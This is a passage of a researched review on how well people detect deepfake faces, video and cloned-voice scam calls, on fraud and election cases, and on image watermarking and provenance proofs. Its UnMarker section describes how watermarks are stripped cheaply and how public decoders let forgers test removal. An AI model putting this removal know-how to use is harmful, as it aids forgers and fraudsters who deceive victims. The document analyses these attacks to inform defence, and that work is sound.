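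### Faces and video

Later research has given more support to the result for faces. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of realistic deepfake faces and found that untrained people tended to score near chance on high-quality ones.

The evidence on video is less clear. Barrington and colleagues note that some studies of people talking on video found accuracy only slightly above chance, while a large study of political speeches found accuracy of at least 80%. Viewers can compare a fake of a well-known politician with what they know of the person's manner and opinions, the kind of context that the 2022 survey left out. In Chen and Goh's *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 adults aged 21 to 40 judged real videos more accurately than deepfakes, and their confidence matched their accuracy better on real videos. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) reviews earlier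 research, which found that people often overestimate their ability to spot fake videos and rely on cues that don't help.

Nearly all these studies test people one at a time. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined a Reddit forum where users assess suspicious media together. A group may notice more than one person would, but its answer would come too late for someone on the phone with a scammer.

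### Scam calls

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones in scam messages. The researchers wrote four scam scripts, including a call from a bank and a lottery prize, and had two human speakers and two commercial AI voices read them. Twenty-two participants each heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half of them human, and labelled each one "AI", "human" or "uncertain".

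The paper reports an accuracy of 37.5% and misleadingly describes this as reliably worse than guessing. The researchers counted every "uncertain" answer as wrong, but the 50% benchmark assumes only two options. The clip-by-clip results imply that between 11% and 21% of answers were "uncertain". Excluding those answers, accuracy was between 42% and 47%. The paper's own measure of how well participants could tell the two kinds of voice apart, which allows for bias, was about zero, so their performance is better described as guessing.

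Many participants cited "um", pauses and hesitations as signs of a human speaker, but the scripts contained the same hesitations for both kinds of voice. Most also took flat, smooth delivery as a sign of AI, and five of the eight human recordings got more "AI" votes than "human" votes. Bhatti and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, that all the voices were male and American, and that nobody was under pressure. The AI voices did not imitate anyone in particular, so the study does not show whether people can recognise a clone of a relative's voice.

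*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults, who each heard or read a scam call. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to 36% when the caller posed as a relative in distress. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not participants thought the caller was a machine, so recognising a fake voice is only part of resisting a scam. Listeners recognised about 70% of the AI callers but only 24% to 46% of the human ones, which was again not much better than chance overall. They were biased towards answering "AI", the reverse of the 2022 result.

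These are answers to a survey question, and "might comply" is a loose measure of a scam's success. Real calls could succeed more or less often, since a frightened parent may think less clearly than a survey participant but also has more reason to check. Heiding and colleagues were more concerned about cost. Scammers can tolerate a low success rate if calls are cheap. They estimated that scam calls by human operators lose money at US wages, while automated calls already appear profitable with several of the AI models they tested.

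Studies of real or simulated victims are very small. Zhang, Xian and Schuab, in *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, interviewed seven people about deepfake scams. Most had relied on familiar voices and the social situation instead of checking who was calling, and they more readily believed impersonations of people they knew moderately well. *It Really Worked!*, a study of simulated scam calls using cloned voices of relatives and friends, had 14 participants.

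### Reported losses

Fraud statistics cannot show how much of the fraud losses come from cloned voices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) received reports of $3.5 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. That total covers all impostor scams, most of which need no AI.

The FBI's annual report on internet crime had a category for AI for the first time in its 2025 edition. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the total as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the category covers complaints that contained references to AI, so it includes fake profiles, forged documents and videos as well as cloned voices. Investment scams made up $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in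 FBI's cybercrime stats*. The remaining $261 million or so includes losses from the "family in distress" calls that AARP, an organisation for older Americans, mentions in its account of the figures. Older adults lost $352 million of the total.

The FBI believes its AI figures may be too low. Many victims never report a scam, which Gallup notes is a problem with official complaint data in general. Some victims will also have failed to recognise a cloned voice, while others may have mistaken a human impressionist for AI. Listeners who cannot reliably tell cloned voices from real ones in an experiment are unlikely to do better when they fill in a complaint form.

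### Elections and doubts about real recordings

The evidence on misinformation is weaker than the evidence on fraud. Barrington and colleagues describe the best-known American case. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the audio was paid $150. The political consultant behind the calls faced criminal charges and was fined $6 million, and the telephone company was fined $1 million. The case shows that a cheap voice clone can reach many voters, but not that it kept any of them from voting. Finding that out would require comparing turnout among people who received the call with turnout among similar people who did not.

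*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes experiments in which political content changed how students judged whether a recording was real, and people were more likely to share video deepfakes than audio ones. These findings do not establish that deepfakes change beliefs or votes.

Deepfakes can also do harm when they fool nobody, because their existence lets dishonest people dismiss true recordings as fake. This benefit, called the "liar's dividend", depends on people being willing to doubt real evidence. Between Müller and Choong's 2021 and 2026 studies, accuracy on generated clips hardly changed, but accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They interpret this as a growing distrust of real speech.

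Other explanations are possible. The real recordings in the two studies came from different collections, and the newer ones may sound more artificial. The game was supposed to present real and generated clips equally often, but players' overall accuracy of 68.7% fits their separate rates for real and generated clips only if about 65% of the clips were generated. If they were, players who saw the right answer after each round would have learned to answer "fake" more often. The mismatch could also come from how the researchers averaged the scores. One of the two authors works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.

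To demonstrate a liar's dividend, an experiment would have to show that some people believe a politician who dismisses a true recording as fake. Even a real rise in suspicion would not be enough by itself. Müller and Choong recommend that media literacy campaigns warn against excessive doubt as well as teach people to spot fakes. The 2022 survey supports this advice, since the participants who caught more fakes because they were more suspicious also rejected more of the real samples.

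## Watermarks and proofs of where media came from

People are poor at spotting generated media, and detection software often depends on cues that an attacker can remove or that newer generators no longer leave. The alternative is to attach evidence of origin to a file when it is created. While a detector estimates whether a file looks or sounds generated, a watermark check tests whether a cooperating generator marked it, and a provenance proof shows that it derives from a signed original through permitted edits only.

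According to the Australian ADM+S Centre's *Google’s SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, Google's checking tool finds only Google's own watermark, SynthID, and cannot recognise AI content in general. An image without the mark may be a real photo or the output of a generator that doesn't use SynthID.

### How a watermark is embedded and read

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google watermarks images. An encoder network makes faint changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and a decoder network later looks for those changes. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator. Other schemes build the watermark into the generator. Tree-Ring Watermarks, for example, put a pattern into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. The pattern changes the picture the model makes, but the picture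 still matches the prompt.

The encoder and decoder are usually trained together. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (Iqbal, 2026) explains this with HiDDeN, an early scheme that several later ones built on. During training, software crops, blurs or compresses each marked image before the decoder receives it. The two networks learn to recover the hidden message more accurately while keeping the marked image close to the original.

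Suppose the message is 48 bits long. The decoder extracts 48 bits from any image, marked or not, and about half of the bits from an unmarked image will match the message by chance. If those bits behave like coin flips, the probability that at least $k$ out of $n$ match is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\frac{1}{2^{n}}.$$

Software that requires 33 matches out of 48 will therefore raise a false alarm on about 0.7% of unmarked images. A stricter threshold lowers that rate but misses more watermarked images. Gowal and colleagues test at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which still means 1,000 false alarms per million unmarked images. This matters because they expect websites to run decoders on most of the content people share.

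### What a watermark should do

*SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey presented at S&P in 2025 whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", sets out the properties that a watermark needs. Its strictest standard for quality is undetectability, which means that without the secret key, no feasible computation can tell the watermarked generator from the original, however many outputs it examines. Weaker standards apply to one output at a time, so a watermark that made a generator draw only dogs could meet them as long as each picture was good.

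For false alarms, Zhao and colleagues require that for every fixed piece of content $x$ made without the key,

$$\Pr_{\text{key}}[\text{Detect}(x) = \text{true}] \le \varepsilon .$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ has to hold for each $x$, not just on average, because otherwise the software could keep wrongly flagging photos in one photographer's style while its overall error rate stayed low. Ordinary detectors have no such guarantee, and their measured error rates rarely fall below one in 1,000.

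A watermark's resistance to removal is always relative to a specific set of changes to the image. No watermark can survive every possible change, since an attacker could replace the image with a different one, and software that still found a watermark there would find one in any image.

Resistance to removal also conflicts with resistance to forgery. If a watermark survives small edits, someone can slightly alter a harmless generated picture to make it offensive, then blame the company whose watermark it carries. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a tolerant check to detect generated content and an exact check, which accepts only unaltered output, to settle whether a company's model was responsible. Forgery could also add to the liar's dividend, since a fake watermark on a genuine photo would help a politician dismiss it as generated.

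Zhao and colleagues conclude that watermarking is "not a silver bullet" but is still worth having. Even a fragile watermark catches people who make no effort to remove it, and it can help AI developers keep generated images out of their training data.

### UnMarker

In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2024) argued that all robust image watermarks share a weakness. A decoder has to look at the same properties in every image, whatever the image shows, and those properties have to survive cropping and compression. In their view, only the overall balance between fine detail and gradual change across the picture meets both requirements. Someone who disturbs that balance can destroy a watermark without knowing how it works or having access to the decoder.

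Kassis and Hengartner tested seven published schemes on 100 images each. Before the attack, every scheme detected all of its own images. The table compares UnMarker with an older attack that rebuilds the image with a diffusion model. LPIPS is an automatic measure of visual difference on which 0 means identical, and they treat 0.15 as the point where changes start to be visible.

| Watermark | Detected after UnMarker | LPIPS | Detected after older attack | LPIPS |
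|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu2 | 0% | 0.10 | 87% | 0.17 |
| HiDDeN | 0% | 0.08 | 3% | 0.18 |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 0.05 | 0% | 0.32 |
| PTW | 11% | 0.14 | 7% | 0.26 |
| Yu1 | 31% | 0.15 | 28% | 0.20 |
| Tree-Ring | 40% | 0.10 | 99% | 0.32 |
| StegaStamp | 43% | 0.08 | 100% | 0.36 |

The results for Tree-Ring and StegaStamp matter most, because both had withstood earlier attacks of this kind. The Yu2 result supports the theory only weakly, because mild cropping alone defeated that scheme. The advantage in image quality depends on the measure. On FID, which compares whole sets of images, the older attack did better on five of the seven schemes. Kassis and Hengartner give LPIPS more weight because FID does not measure the quality of individual images.

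"UnMarker: A Universal Attack on Defensive Image Watermarking" calls the watermarks it attacks useless because detection fell below 50%, the share of fakes that a coin flip would catch. But a coin flip would also flag half of all genuine photos, whereas the StegaStamp decoder's threshold keeps false alarms below about 1%. Suppose half of a set of suspicious images are generated, and UnMarker has processed all of those. An image in which the decoder still finds the watermark is about 98% likely to be generated, while one in which it finds none is still 37% likely to be. After the attack, a detected watermark is therefore still strong evidence that an image was generated, but a missing one is weak evidence that it is genuine. A single forged image that escapes detection can still harm its victim.

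Processing an image took up to five minutes on a rented machine and cost less than $3. Kassis and Hengartner also tried to recover the lost watermarks with a standard method for cleaning up manipulated images, but detection dropped further, to 15% for StegaStamp and 16% for Tree-Ring.

SynthID was not among the seven schemes. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that UnMarker worked on it more than half the time. Kassis told The Register that detection fell from 100% to around 21%, a figure that appears in the United Nations University's *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense*. This is weaker evidence than the results in the paper because it comes without the number of images or the false alarm rate.

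Gowal and colleagues at Google write that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the main attacks difficult and expensive. In 2026 a software developer announced that he could strip Google's SynthID watermark from images or insert it into other pictures, and Google said this was untrue, according to TechYes' *Google SynthID AI watermarking system reverse engineered*.

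One proposed defence uses two watermarks, one in the fine detail of an image and one in its gradual changes. Iqbal combined HiDDeN with StegaStamp and found that one watermark stayed readable after either half of UnMarker alone. Applying both halves in sequence removed both watermarks but degraded the picture more. The defence is a modest gain, because the full version of UnMarker already includes both halves.

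### Proving that an edited photo is genuine

Provenance proofs help verify genuine photos rather than detect fakes. Under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, a camera signs each photo along with details such as the time and place. Leica, Sony and Nikon have developed cameras that do this. The camera computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the photo, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but changing a single pixel changes the hash and invalidates the signature.

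This is a problem for newspapers, which routinely crop and shrink photos or blur faces. Under C2PA, approved editing software signs the edited version, but readers then have to trust the software and the security of its key. *VerITAS*, by Datta, Chen and Boneh (S&P 2025), removes the need for that trust with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it.

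Suppose an editor crops a signed photo. Write $w$ for the original, $\sigma$ for the camera's signature, $vk$ for its public key, $f$ for the crop and $x$ for the published picture. The editor publishes $x$, $f$ and $vk$ with a proof that she knows a $w$ and a $\sigma$ for which

$$f(w) = x \;\wedge\; \text{Verify}(vk, w, \sigma) = 1 .$$

The reader's browser checks the proof, confirms that the key belongs to a certified camera, and compares the edit $f$ with a list of permitted edits, such as the one the Associated Press publishes. The reader never receives $w$, so the proof reveals nothing about a bystander whom the editor cropped out.

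The crop is easy to prove. The difficulty is showing that the camera's hash really came from the secret original, which at 30 megapixels takes up about 90 MB. Standard hashes use operations that are very expensive to prove. VerITAS instead multiplies the list of pixel values $v$ by a large public table of numbers $A$, giving $h = Av$ in modular arithmetic, and then compresses $h$ with a second hash. To check $h$ without redoing the whole multiplication, the proof system picks random numbers $r$ and tests whether

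$$r^{\top}h = (r^{\top}A)\,v .$$

A wrong $h$ would almost certainly fail. The editor must also prove that every pixel value lies between 0 and 255, because if larger values were allowed, a dishonest editor could construct a different set of pixel values with the same hash.

For a 30-megapixel photo, this part of the proof took 24 minutes to produce and more than three minutes to check. An optimised version took about an hour to produce, at an estimated cost of $2.42, but only 0.22 seconds to check. Proving the edit itself took 2.3 minutes for a crop from 33 megapixels to the size The New York Times uses, and 3.2 minutes per colour channel for a resize. Datta and colleagues reported that checking in the browser took about two seconds.

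A signer with more computing power, such as an AI company signing its own images, can do extra work at the start so that the editor only has to prove the edit. The paper reports that this proof takes under five minutes, although the proof for blurring a tenth of a newspaper-sized photo took 5.8 minutes, not counting setup. Datta and colleagues built and timed the two parts of the proof separately, so an integrated system could perform differently.

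To use VerITAS, camera makers would have to adopt its new hash, and anyone editing a photo would need a powerful computer. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, put its memory use at up to 120 GB and propose a successor that also trusts only the camera. *Trust Nobody* (Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues), presented at S&P in 2025, describes a system that produces the proof on an ordinary laptop while keeping the original photo confidential. One version works with C2PA signatures. Video is harder because editing software compresses the result and discards some of the data, so the proof has to cover the compression too. VerITAS leaves this problem open, but Eva, also presented at S&P in 2025, addresses it with proofs for compressed video.

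### Hard cases

A watermark check and a signature check can both work perfectly and still leave a reader without an answer:

| Image | Detection software | Watermark check | Signature or provenance proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photo from an ordinary camera | May raise a false alarm | Nothing found | None |
| Generated image from a model that adds no watermark | May miss it | Nothing found | None |
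| Signed photo of a staged scene | Should find nothing wrong | Nothing found | Valid |
| Signed photo of a generated image on a screen | Uncertain | May find the image's watermark | Valid |

A genuine unsigned photo and an unmarked fake give the same results on watermark and signature checks. Only detection software could tell them apart, and it is unreliable on images from unfamiliar generators. As long as most cameras do not sign photos, a missing signature is weak evidence that an image is fake. Treating unsigned photos as suspect would mostly hurt people with ordinary phones, including witnesses to real events.

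A signature on a staged photo is valid because the camera did record the scene. Permitted edits can also mislead. Datta and colleagues give the example of cropping a photo of Alice and Bob to suggest that Bob was alone.

Photographing a screen is a more direct way to abuse a signing camera. Datta and colleagues suggest checking the focal length in the signed data, which is likely to differ between a nearby screen and a real street, but they expect attackers to adapt. A watermark in the displayed image could also help. StegaStamp is designed to survive printing and rephotographing, so a decoder might find its mark in a photo that carries a valid camera signature. An attacker could also steal a camera's key. The C2PA standard lets the authorities revoke a stolen key, but only after someone notices the theft.

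### Deployment and legal duties

Watermarks are already in wide use. Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to Gowal and colleagues, and on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026). OpenAI adopted SynthID that month and uses it alongside C2PA data. This makes sense because websites often strip attached data by accident, whereas a watermark is part of the picture. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell from the summer of 2026. The watermark was still readable after people had shared screenshots of the image on several platforms, but this was an easy case because there was no sign that the forger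 had tried to remove it.

Anyone can now check for the SynthID watermark through Gemini, Search and Chrome, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. This helps readers, but it also lets forgers test whether an attack has worked. Kassis and Hengartner's UnMarker assumed that forgers could not do this because companies would keep their decoders private. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries as one way to reduce such risks.

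Proofs of editing are much further from everyday use. The technology company Succinct offers software for taking signed photos, but its signatures and proofs fail after any edit. Its documentation lists proofs of edit history as future work.

Governments have mostly placed marking duties on the companies that provide generators. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties phased in over time. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format". Zhao and colleagues note that the Act's explanatory text lists watermarks and cryptographic methods as possible techniques but leaves the details to later guidance. California's AI Transparency Act, signed with a 2026 start date, requires a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, and a public tool for detecting it. China has required labels on potentially misleading generated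 media since 2023 and, according to Iqbal, extended this in 2025 to both visible and invisible labels. The news site paNOW reports that Canada relies on a voluntary 2023 code, which calls for developers to provide a free and reliable detection method. Duties on providers will do little to stop fraudsters who run open models on their own computers and turn off the watermark.
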